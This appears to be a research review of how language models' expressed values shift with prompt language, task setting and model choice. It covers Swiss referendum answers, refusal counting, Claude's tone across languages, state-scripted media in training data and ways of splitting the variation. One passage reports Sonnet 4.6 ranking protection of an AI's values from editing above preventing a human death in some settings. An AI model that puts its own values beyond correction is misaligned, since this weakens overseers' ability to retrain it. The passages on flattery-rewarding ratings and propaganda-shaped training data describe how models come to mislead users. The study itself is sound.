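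GPT-5.4's consistency may instead come from memory. Its German answers matched the actual vote result 97.9% of the time, and a model that repeats a result it has read about will give the same answer in every language. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release. But he reports figures only for Command A and Llama 4, both from spring 2025, so this check is weak evidence about GPT-5.4.

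The large effects of prompt language are also hard to interpret as political views. The 48 proposals include both progressive and conservative ones, so Llama's 94% approval in Italian doesn't fit a coherent political position. A tendency to say yes in Italian, whatever the question, would explain it better. The effects don't follow Swiss opinion either, because differences between models' German and French answers did not match those between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons.

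### What refusals do to Mistral's Romansh figure

Mistral's shift from 17% yes in German to 82% in Romansh is the largest in the study, but Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions. The 82% is based on about 28 answers, 23 of them yes. If all 20 refusals counted as no, the share would be 48%. If they all counted as yes, it would be 90%. Even 48% is far above 17%, so Mistral's yes share is higher in Romansh either way, but the size of the shift is very uncertain.

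The refusals also affect the 50% consistency figure. Barmettler dropped refused answers and compared the rest, which meant that many of Mistral's votes counted as consistent if the answers in just three languages matched. The true consistency may be lower. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in comparisons between models, because researchers often drop answers they can't parse or treat them as refusals.

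Refusal rates also vary with the language and the amount of information provided. Gemini refused 98% of the short German questions and 54% of the short Romansh ones, but 13% of the German questions when it received the whole booklet. Grok, however, refused more often in French and German when the text was longer. Reporting only the answers would leave out these differences in refusals, which may be the largest a user would notice.

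### How the setting changes the answers

Unlike the order of the options, the task a model is working on is a meaningful difference between prompts. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Sonnet 4.6, make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of countries or outcomes. The models chose, for example, which country has the more interesting culture, or whether to avert a death or receive a million dollars. They made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task, and could reason before choosing.

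Changing the task significantly changed the models' country preferences in 37% of comparisons. Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models, at 55%. The researchers ran extra checks on Llama 3.3 70B, whose preferences changed significantly in 37% of comparisons when they changed the task, 10% when they reworded the prompt, and 5% when they changed how randomly the model samples its answers.

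The models ranked the 50 outcomes in nearly the same order in every setting, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the trade-offs between outcomes were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio exaggerates the variation because it compares the extremes of five settings; between two settings, the typical ratio was 1.55. Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from having its values edited above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, and for none of them when it had no task.

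All five models moved towards countries of the Global South in video scripts and towards richer countries when they had no task, so the shifts are not random. They are not necessarily measurement errors either, since a person might also write differently for a newspaper and for Reddit. But they make a profile from bare multiple-choice questions a poor guide to how an assistant will treat a bakery plan. In free-form texts, the ranking of nine models on emotions and personality traits also changed with the setting, though the underlying differences were tiny.

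Measured values also vary with the length of the answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred the values of five small models from their choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They then asked the models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments on each dilemma, with the most important values first. The priorities inferred from the choices correlated only weakly with those in the arguments, and the priorities in 5 arguments differed from those in 10 or 20. Part of the mismatch between choices and arguments may arise because choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks.

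### Questionnaires compared with decisions

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared what models say about themselves with what they recommend. Ten models rated how well 40 short descriptions of people's values fitted them. They also answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, where each option reflected a different value. Across five wordings of the instructions, the questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% on average and the decisions by 2.5%. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.32, so the questionnaire was both less stable and a poor guide to the advice. (People did little better, at 0.41.)

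Some of the extra stability probably comes from averaging over thousands of questions instead of 40. The advice choices may also have been too easy to reveal differences, since any competent adviser will pick an option that is plainly the most sensible. All ten models chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 or more, and so did the average of 47 human participants. The result doesn't show that the ten models would be equally warm or frank in their own words.

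The questionnaire gave similar profiles in English and in a validated Chinese translation, with correlations of at least 0.954. This is evidence against large effects of language on broad priorities, but a correlation can stay high even if every score rises or falls together.

### The reply to the sceptics

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* that instability is less widespread than the sceptics suggest. They tested models on 8,000 questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Large models were about as consistent as people when the wording changed, and fairly consistent between languages and between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They were more consistent on women's rights than on euthanasia. However, GPT-4 translated the questions, which may have made answers in different languages look more alike.

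The main reply is that chance is a poor explanation for a gap that keeps its direction with new wordings, other models and a different kind of test. But many artefacts are systematic. All nine models in the work on option order favoured the last option, so agreement among models on a questionnaire with a fixed order would prove little. Getting the same result from methods with different weaknesses is much better evidence than repeating one method.

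A finding by Levy Yeyati and colleagues passes part of this test. They gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times each, and found 13 shifts between languages that did not depend on a handful of statements. They then used a translation program to make new Spanish and French versions, which changed the wording of 55 of the 62 Spanish statements. With these versions, 12 of the 13 shifts kept their direction and still did not depend on a handful of statements, so the official translations can't be the main cause.

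On the economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10, the models shifted in different directions. In French, GPT-3.5 moved 4.8 points to the right, while GPT-5.2 moved 1.7 points to the left. Shifts on the social axis were more consistent than the paper stresses. Every model except GPT-3.5 moved towards the libertarian end in both Spanish and French, with both sets of translations, although some of these shifts were small. Other wordings and a second questionnaire changed the size of some shifts and sometimes their direction. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings between models reversed outside English, though some of those models were nearly tied.

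Differences between models can also persist when the format changes. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) measured how far seven models favoured China in forced choices, then asked them to explain their reasoning before answering. The direction stayed the same for six models, and the seventh was close to neutral both times.

The sceptics' argument applies less to training experiments. When a base model's answers to the same test become more supportive after training on supportive examples, and more opposed after training on opposing ones, a quirk of the test can't easily explain both results.

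The table applies this standard to some of the main findings.

| Finding | Checks it has passed | Checks it has failed or not faced |
|---|---|---|
| Models express similar views on gender equality in every language | Many wordings and models, fixed and open answers | Few tests in languages with little training data |
| Prompt language pulls answers on religion and sexual morality towards speakers' views | Survey items and numerical ratings, several companies' models | A small test of open-ended advice found little change |
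| Models lean left | Many models and questionnaires | Failed on Swiss votes |
| Language moves a model's political position | New translations and repeated runs | No common direction across models; varies by questionnaire |
| Opus 4.7 is more cautious than Sonnet 4.6 | Labelled conversations, users' impressions | No independent labeller, identical prompts or control for length |
| Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian | Labelled conversations | No independent labeller or identical prompts |
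| Mistral approves more proposals in Romansh than in German | Any treatment of the refusals | No rewording; may be a habit of saying yes |

The two findings about Claude have not been refuted. They come from real conversations, so option order, forced choice and translated questions can't explain them. But both depend on labels assigned by Sonnet 4.6. Errors in those labels are more likely to differ between languages than between two Claude models, so the Hindi result is less certain.

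### What a sound comparison needs

Each of these problems has a practical remedy:

- Human translators who know the language well should write the prompts. A second, independent translation can show whether the result depends on the first.
- Researchers should use several wordings of each question, vary the order of any options and collect repeated answers. A gap between two languages is convincing only if it is larger than the gap between two wordings in one language.
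- Refusals need their own column for every model and language. Counting them all one way and then all the other gives the range within which the result could lie.
- Models should answer in their own words, on tasks that people actually bring to them, and researchers should report the length of the replies.
- Speakers of each language should check the labels on replies that the model originally wrote in that language. A second labelling model from another company would help reveal errors that Claude might share with itself.

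Such a study of the bakery plan could be done with 3,000 replies, five from each of three models to each of ten wordings in 20 languages. That is about 1% of the number of conversations that Anthropic labelled. Most of the money would go to translators for 19 languages and readers for all 20.

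## Whether the data in each language explains the language differences

A study confirming that Claude is warmer in Hindi would not explain why. Anthropic raises three possible explanations: scarce data in some languages, different kinds of text, and learned conversational norms. They lead to different predictions, and there is now some evidence on each.

### What each explanation predicts

If scarce data causes the differences, Claude should come closest to its intended behaviour in the languages with the most data and stray furthest from it in those with the least. This explanation doesn't predict the direction, since a model whose value training had little effect in Hindi might be too warm, too blunt or just erratic. Claude should also fall short in other ways in the same languages, and Anthropic does report differences between languages in what Claude knows and how it handles sensitive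 requests.

Scarce data could also make the differences between languages smaller. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, expect a model's answers in a language to be less likely to differ from its English answers when it has less pretraining data in that language. A model with little Hindi data may fall back on what it learned in English and so express much the same values in both languages.

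If the differences between languages come from the kinds of text in each language's data, they should vary by subject. Suppose the Russian data contains many business reports and the Hindi data very few. The values the assistant expresses in the two languages should then differ more in responses about business plans than in responses about grief.

The explanation from norms overlaps with this one, because a model learns norms largely from text. Comparing the same kind of text across languages helps separate them. Hindi consultants may write warmer memos than Russian consultants, which is a difference in norms, or the Hindi data may contain fewer memos. If Claude has learned a norm, its manner should resemble the way speakers address each other, but the substance of its answers should stay the same. Claude would still tell the bakery owner who writes in Hindi that her revenue forecast is too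 optimistic, but in kinder words.

### How much data each language has

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In its July 2026 crawl, English was the main language of 40.6% of pages and Arabic of 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives almost the same shares for an earlier crawl, and 1.1% for Indonesian. Russian accounts for 6.5% of pages in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), and Hindi for about 0.2% in *Chitrakshara* (2026). Russian's share of pages is about twice its speakers' share of the world's population, while Arabic's is about a sixth. Pages vary in length, so these figures only roughly indicate the amount of text in each language.

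Models' training data is probably even more English than Common Crawl. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the language mix by having open models generate 100,000 random sequences each and counting the languages. English made up a much larger share of these sequences than of Common Crawl. The method assumes that a model's random output mirrors its training data.

Public post-training data is more skewed toward English. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) found that one widely used collection, SmolTalk, is 99.3% English and that another, Tulu, is also overwhelmingly English. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with many different models. Of these, 76.3% were in English, one was in Arabic, and one was in Hindi. A sample that matched the languages of the world's internet users would have had about 31 in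 Arabic and 29 in Hindi. A preference dataset of 60,000 comparisons with the same mix as the LMSYS sample would have about 100 in Hindi.

Companies also commission data that they keep private, so the public figures may understate how much data some languages have. Burkert and colleagues place Arabic in their top tier, despite its small web share, because the leading labs invest in it specifically. Counting datasets can also overstate how much data a language has. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found ten safety datasets for Swahili and eight for French, but several of the Swahili ones relabel the same pool of tweets.

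The table compares Claude's profile with two of the explanations. The third makes no firm prediction here, because Anthropic has not published what kinds of text Claude learned from in each language.

| Language | Share of web pages | Where Claude stands out | Scarce data | Conversational norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41% | Rigor, most caution, depth | Fits | Fits poorly, given American English's reputation for praise |
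| Russian | 6.5% | Rigor | Fits | Fits a reputation for blunt criticism |
| Dutch | Far below English | Most candor | Fits poorly | Fits a reputation for directness |
| Arabic | 0.65% | Warmth, most deference, brevity | Fits partly | Fits a reputation for courtesy |
| Hindi | 0.2% | Most warmth | Fits | Fits a reputation for courtesy |

On warmth and rigor, the order of the languages closely matches the amount of data in each. Russian has the second-largest web share of the eight languages that *How Hyper-Datafication* lists, and German is close behind at 5.7%. If the amount of data explains the order, Claude should be nearly as rigorous in German as in Russian, but Anthropic's written account doesn't give German's position.

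The data in each language explains the differences on the other axes less well. Claude shows more candor in Dutch than in English, although English has far more data. It is also more deferential in Arabic than in Hindi, although Arabic has about three times as many web pages and the labs give it special attention.

The norms column is based on national stereotypes, which can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. English is the only clear mismatch, and even that is debatable because people with many different norms write to Claude in English. A proper test would compare Claude's replies with the feedback that speakers of each language actually give each other.

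Anthropic's description of the warmth in Hindi and Arabic is also ambiguous. It includes polite language, which a norm of courtesy would explain, but also affirmation of people's ideas and work, which courtesy doesn't require when the ideas or work are weak.

### Whether value training carries over to other languages

Recent experiments suggest that a large part of the effect of value training, which is mostly in English, carries over to other languages. The scarce-data explanation, however, assumes that much of this effect is lost.

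Weeber and colleagues first compared models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, using statements from European voting-advice websites. Six of the 15 models answered consistently enough to analyse, and their political stances differed little between languages. A model could have separate opinions in each language that agree by coincidence, so the researchers tested whether opinions pass from one language to another by changing them in English only. They used DPO with statements from English-language party manifestos to train two small models, Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, towards the left or the right.

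The answers in all five languages shifted almost uniformly, whereas only the English answers should have moved if each language had its own opinions. The clearest exception to this pattern was Llama after right-wing training, which differed significantly between languages on the welfare state.

These five languages are all Western, have plenty of data and use the Latin alphabet, so transfer between them should be easier than from English to Hindi. Seawell and colleagues' helpfulness and coding data was all in English, but they tested the model's compassion for animals in a wider range of languages, including English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Thai.

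| Model | English questions | Non-English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| After helpfulness training | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| After coding training | 65.2% | 48.6% |

Helpfulness training in English removed about two fifths of the score in both groups. A developer can therefore weaken a value in Hindi without using any Hindi in that training. The two groups' scores are harder to compare with each other because the English and non-English questions were different.

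The result was different for general moral reasoning. The coding model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 percentage points in English, but the two were about level on a combined test in English, Malay and Hindi. Seawell and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to Hindi. The coding model answered Hindi questions in Hindi 60% of the time, compared with 23% for the helpfulness model, and both models scored lower when they answered in Hindi.

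That explanation doesn't match the paper's figures. The coding model trailed by 5.3 points in Hindi and 0.8 in Malay, and each of the three languages supplied a third of the questions. If it led by 25.5 points in English, it should have been about 6 points ahead overall, but it was 1 point behind. Either the English lead was much smaller in the combined test, or one of the numbers is wrong. The result is weak evidence that moral reasoning fails to transfer.

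Training for skills produces similar results to training for values. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models in one of eleven languages at a time and tested them in all of them. Much of the improvement carried over to the other languages, and English was often not the best language to train in. Transfer was less effective for languages with little data, such as Swahili and Telugu, where training in the language itself helped more. This supports a moderate version of the scarce-data explanation, in which value training has a weaker effect in Hindi.

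Earlier work reviewed by Weeber and colleagues also found transfer between languages. Neplenbroek and others used English data to reduce social bias and toxicity. DPO also lowered bias in other languages, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western ones. In 2024, Choenni and others fine-tuned models on Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian and tested their cultural values in twelve languages. The choice of training language had only a small effect, though the values changed in different ways across the test languages.

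Even if the effects of reward training transferred perfectly between languages, the values the assistant expresses in each language would still differ if they differed before that training. Explaining the remaining gap requires looking at the pretraining text in each language.

### How state media in the training data changes answers

The best evidence that the kinds of text in the training data matter comes from research on politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether governments that control the press also influence language models through that data.

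They collected about 531,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages with the same wording. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Commercial models could complete 3% to 10% of distinctive phrases from this material when given the first half, so the models had probably trained on it.

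Waight and colleagues then experimented with Llama 2 13B, giving it additional pretraining on Chinese documents followed by ordinary post-training in English. Almost 80% of the time, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers to Chinese prompts that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and random Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

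The effect was strongest in Chinese. It was also large in Japanese and somewhat smaller in Korean, both of which share some written tokens with Chinese, and it appeared in English too. Text in one language can therefore change a model's answers mostly in that language, and English post-training does not necessarily remove the difference. Weeber and colleagues found uniform shifts across five languages, which is compatible with this result because those languages share an alphabet and many word fragments.

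The same pattern appears in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English versions of the same questions, with both answers translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. When a language model judged the answers, the effect was larger in the bigger models: 88% for Claude Opus and 69% for Claude Sonnet, and 84% for GPT-4o and 73% for GPT-3.5. Questions that real users had asked gave similar results.

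Finally, the researchers compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. Where the press is less free, models answered more favourably about the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and people under such governments may also write more favourably about them without any script, or avoid writing criticism. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive and rest their case on all six together. They also can't tell how closely their experiment resembles the training of a commercial model.

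In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extended the count to 114 languages. They extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a large open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. "State media" includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so a high share of state media doesn't necessarily mean a high share of propaganda.

| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Portion of those from government-controlled outlets |
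|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | not listed |
| Chinese | 0.2% | not listed |

The figure for Chinese can be consistent with the 1.64% in CulturaX because the two studies counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted matching text anywhere. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is 0.2%. Counting websites may therefore miss most of the state-written text in Chinese, and the true shares in other languages could also be higher than the table shows.

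The mix can also change without any decision by an AI developer. In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came after independent outlets blocked web crawlers. State media as a whole still made up only about 0.2% of the English data.

State media can also affect answers without any training, because many assistants now search for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval. Li and colleagues gave four models 720 questions about disputed territories, such as Crimea, and supplied articles from state media. A country's articles moved the answers towards its own claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. When the models received articles from all the countries in a dispute, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia, which the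 researchers used as the standard for accuracy. An assistant that searches mainly in the user's language could therefore give different answers in Russian and Ukrainian even if its training had been balanced.

None of these experiments measured warmth or rigor. Favouring a government is very different from deferring to a user, so the experiments don't show that Claude is most deferential in Arabic because Arabic has a high share of controlled state media. They do establish a mechanism that could apply to feedback on a bakery plan. To test whether it does, researchers could add Hindi business reports to a model's pretraining data and see whether its advice in Hindi becomes more rigorous.

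### Whether languages share value representations

Work on models' internal activity helps explain why training in one language affects others. At each layer, a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, used these numbers to find a direction for each of ten basic values, such as benevolence, tradition and power:

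value vector = average activity in replies that express the value − average activity in replies that do not

Adding this vector to the model's activity as it writes should make the model express the value more. The researchers took their vectors from English conversations and tested them on a values questionnaire in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. The vectors also worked in those languages, so the model must use at least partly the same internal direction in all of them.

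Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, found transfer in the other direction. They wrote dilemmas about 12 Chinese social values, such as integrity and patriotism, and translated them into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. Each dilemma offered one action that upheld the value and one that sacrificed it. Vectors from the Chinese versions also increased support for the values in the other five languages.

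But before steering, the models didn't express the values equally in every language. Mistral 7B's score for agreement with the value-supporting actions was 63.6 in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian. Steering reduced the gap between its highest and lowest scores among four languages from 28 points to 10. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap grew from 7 points to 8 because steering raised its Russian score far more than the others.

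A model can therefore represent a value with the same direction in two languages and still express it more strongly in one. The Hindi and Russian versions of a request could activate the same representation of encouragement to different degrees because of scarce data, different kinds of text or a learned norm. The steering results are evidence against a model keeping a separate set of values for each language, but they don't support any one of these three explanations over the others. Neither study included Hindi, and tests of integrity or benevolence may not predict how a model balances praise with criticism.

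### Which differences developers should remove

If scarce data makes Claude less rigorous in Hindi, that is a fault, because the bakery owner gets a weaker review than she would have in Russian. Anthropic mentions that it may serve some language communities less well. The natural remedy is more value training and testing in Hindi. Given how well training transfers, a modest amount might be enough.

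If the mix of texts is skewed, developers should change the pretraining data, for example by adding missing kinds of writing or limiting state-scripted news. Training the model to answer alike in every language would be a poor substitute. Waight and colleagues point out that companies could remove the visible difference between languages by translating prompts behind the scenes or by extensive fine-tuning, but the influence of state media would remain.

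A norm that a model learns from the data in one language may not need correcting. Feedback that sounds suitably frank in Dutch could seem rude in Hindi, and making the two identical would serve one group of users worse. Politeness can justify gentler wording, but it is a poor reason to leave out a warning about a lease. English is also not a neutral standard. Pourdavood argues that a constitution written by a particular group can carry that group's cultural perspective into the model.

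There is little evidence about what speakers of each language want. Anthropic writes that it doesn't know what kinds of variation its users would like and that finding out would mean weighing the views of each language's speakers. Existing preference data is of limited help because little of it comes from them. Developers often translate English comparisons instead, and *CAPO* (2025) warns that the translations carry over biases from the source language and may not reflect speakers' real preferences.

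Collecting more ratings from Hindi speakers would help, but quick ratings can reward flattery, as happened with the GPT-4o update. A better study would give Hindi and Russian speakers Claude's feedback, in their own language, on the same plan with a flawed forecast. It would ask whether they liked the tone and then, separately, what they thought was wrong with the plan. The warmer tone in Hindi is worth keeping if Hindi readers like it and notice the flaw as often as Russian readers do. If they like it but miss the flaw more often, the tone is obscuring information they need.

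## Whether the model or the language makes the larger difference

The bakery owner could change the feedback on her plan by writing in another language or choosing another model. Which change matters more depends on the models, the languages and the topic. In recent studies that vary both, the prompt language affects political answers about as much as the country a model comes from, and often more when the topic is China. Individual models can differ by much more than either of these effects, even when the same company made them.

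### Splitting the variation into parts

A fair comparison tests every model in every language. If researchers tested one model in English and another in Hindi, a difference in their expressed values could come from either the model or the language. The summary of Tran's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (2026) mixes up the two when it describes Claude in Arabic as warmer than "other language models", since Anthropic compared Claude only with itself.

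Suppose two models have the following average warmth scores. The numbers are invented, and positive scores lean towards warmth.

| | English | Hindi | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model B | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Language average | −0.25 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

Each score is a sum of four numbers:

score = overall average + model effect + language effect + interaction

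A model's effect is its average score minus the overall average. This is +0.15 for A and −0.15 for B. The language effect, calculated the same way, is +0.20 for Hindi and −0.20 for English. Adding the effects of A and Hindi to the overall average gives a predicted score of 0.30 for A in Hindi. The actual score is 0.40, and the difference of 0.10 is the interaction. It arises because switching from English to Hindi raises A's score by 0.6 but B's by only 0.2.

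The language accounts for 55% of the variation, the model for 31% and the interaction for 14%. These shares come from squaring the effects, which gives 0.04 for the language, 0.0225 for the model and 0.01 for the interaction, a total of 0.0725.

These shares depend heavily on which models and languages the researchers chose. Suppose that a third model, C, scores −0.8 in English and −0.6 in Hindi, and that A scores −0.1 and B scores −0.3 in Dutch.

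| Comparison | Model | Language | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B in English and Hindi | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| A and C in English and Hindi | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| A and B in English and Dutch | 82% | 9% | 9% |

When model C replaces model B, Hindi still raises warmth by an average of 0.4. Language's share of the variation falls from 55% to 19% only because A and C differ more than A and B do. So a claim that language explains half of the variation is true only of a particular set of models and languages.

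The shares also describe averages, not individual replies. If replies vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1, language accounts for about 4% of all the variation in the first comparison, not 55%. In a small study with 25 replies behind each average, chance alone would produce an interaction about as large as the one in this example.

Comparing the widest gaps can't replace this calculation, because the widest gap tends to grow with the number of things compared. If models and languages varied equally, both following a bell curve, the widest gap among 20 languages would still be about 2.2 times the widest gap among three models. Anthropic's study of Claude covers 20 languages and three models, so its data would allow a proper split of the variation between the two. But its written account gives sizes only for the differences between models, the widest of which was 0.38 standard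 deviations.

For someone choosing between models, the interaction between model and language can matter more than either one's share. In the first example, switching from A to B lowers warmth by 0.5 in Hindi but only 0.1 in English, so the choice of model matters mainly to the Hindi speaker. Barmettler's results on Swiss votes show that language affects some real models more than others. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the proposals, while Mistral Large did so on 50%.

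### US and Chinese models writing about politics

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested two US models and two Chinese ones in English and Chinese. The study inserted 60 political issues from news coverage, half about the United States and half about China, into 100 templates of realistic writing requests, such as a letter to the user's boss or the plot of a novel. Each model answered 36,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each text as supportive, neutral or critical of the issue, or as a refusal. Its labels agreed with human labels about equally well in both languages, so labeller bias probably doesn't explain the language effects.

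The table shows the share of supportive texts minus the share of critical ones, in percentage points, calculated from the published results.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
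| Qwen 3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On Chinese issues, all four models were critical on balance in English, but three were supportive on balance in Chinese. Language accounts for 70% of the variation on these issues, the model for 24% and the interaction between them for 6%. On US issues, the model accounts for 88%, the interaction for 11% and language for less than 1%.

Language affected answers on US issues even though its share there is tiny. Chinese prompts made the US models more supportive and the Chinese models more critical, so the shifts nearly cancel out in the language average and appear in the interaction instead. Opposite shifts on different issues also cancel out. Supporting an issue on the US list doesn't always mean supporting the United States, because the list includes panda diplomacy and China's cooperation with Russia against the United States.

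Lim and Röttger avoid this cancelling by comparing the full set of labels issue by issue. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of percentages are:

divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

P and Q are the two sets, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero when the sets are identical. The average divergence was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between US and Chinese models, so language had a slightly larger effect overall. The difference was statistically significant. Language had the larger effect on many Chinese issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, where GPT-4o-mini was mostly neutral in English but usually supportive in Chinese. The model's country of origin had the larger effect on most US issues.

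However, averaging by country hides differences between models from the same country. On Chinese issues, the US and Chinese averages are 16.6 points apart, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama, both American, are 14.8 points apart. Comparing the effect of language with the effect of origin can therefore understate how much the choice of model matters. The study also can't show why the US and Chinese models differ, because their training differs in many ways, and Lim and Röttger call their claims about origin descriptive.

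### Describing politically sensitive photographs

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with models that can read images. They collected 21,708 responses in Chinese and English from nine small open models, seven of them Chinese. Most prompts asked for a neutral description of a photograph, often of a subject that China censors. The rest were text-only questions about a named person or event.

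The researchers measured state-aligned framing, meaning that a response advances the Chinese government's official account. In one example, a model described a 1989 photograph of tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade that conveyed national pride. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 16.0% of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of responses to English prompts as state-aligned.

A Chinese prompt multiplied the odds of state-aligned framing by 3.67 when the type of task and the model's origin were held constant. (The odds are the number of responses with the framing divided by the number without it.) Chinese origin multiplied them by 4.31. Origin had the larger effect when measured by odds, but language had the larger effect in percentage points. The next table gives both measures without those controls, for Claude and a second judge, GPT-5.5.

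| Judge | Language gap | Origin gap | Odds ratio, language | Odds ratio, origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.1 points | 8.9 points | 3.06 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9 points | 5.5 points | 2.24 | 1.71 |

The interaction between model and language also depends on the scale used. By Claude's labels, switching to Chinese raised the rate from 7.1% to 18.7% in Chinese models and from 1.6% to 6.4% in the others. The rise in percentage points is more than twice as large for the Chinese models. But the odds tripled for the Chinese models and quadrupled for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Percentage points show how many more users would see the framing, while odds are better for comparing models that start from very different rates.

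Even the larger percentage-point gap for language depends partly on the choice of models. Seven of the nine models are Chinese, and these had a larger language gap than the other two. If the two groups were weighted equally, the language gap by Claude's labels would shrink to 8.2 points, slightly less than the origin gap. By GPT-5.5's labels, the language gap would still be larger, at about 8 points compared with 5.5 for origin.

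A check by three human experts gives some reason to trust GPT-5.5 more than Claude on this comparison. In the 200 responses they checked, a majority of the experts found state-aligned framing in 35 from the Chinese models and six from the non-Chinese models. Claude missed 17 of the 35 and all of the six, which would make the gap between the two groups look too large. GPT-5.5 missed about half in both groups. Six responses are very few, but the ratio between the groups in the experts' labels was also close to GPT-5.5's.

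The effect of language is much better established than the effect of origin. Chinese prompts increased the framing in all nine models, according to both judges, and each model served as its own control. The comparison by origin includes only two non-Chinese models, Pixtral and Llama, which is too few for any standard test that counts each model once to reach statistical significance.

The type of task mattered more than the model or the language. When a prompt named a subject in words, 36.5% of the responses contained state-aligned framing, compared with 9.8% when the prompt showed a photograph of the same subject. Models may have failed to recognize some of the people and events in the photographs.

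Yang and colleagues contrast their results with those of Pan and Xu, who put 145 political questions to nine text models and found that language had a much smaller effect than origin. One possible reason is that Pan and Xu measured refusals, the length of answers and complete inaccuracy. Refusals depended little on language in the photograph study too, at 3.4% in Chinese and 4.9% in English, so counting only refusals would have missed most of the language effect there.

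### Versions from one developer

Four of the nine models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. State-aligned framing rose from 4.8% in the oldest to 7.2%, 21.4% and 33.0% in the newest. That 28-point rise is about three times the average gap between languages or between origins.

Treating each model separately therefore changes the answer. The variance between the nine models' rates is at least 86 squared percentage points, compared with 26 for the average difference between the languages. The 86 is a minimum because it uses the four Qwen rates and assumes that the remaining models match the average of their group. In this experiment, the effect of language is comparable to that of a model's country of origin but smaller than that of the individual model.

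The rise cannot be attributed to one training decision, because the later Qwen models are also slightly larger and the newest has a different architecture. Their answers also grew from a median of about 200 characters to about 800, which leaves more room for an official account. Length is less likely to explain the language effect, since every model wrote shorter answers in Chinese, although a Chinese character carries more content than a letter.

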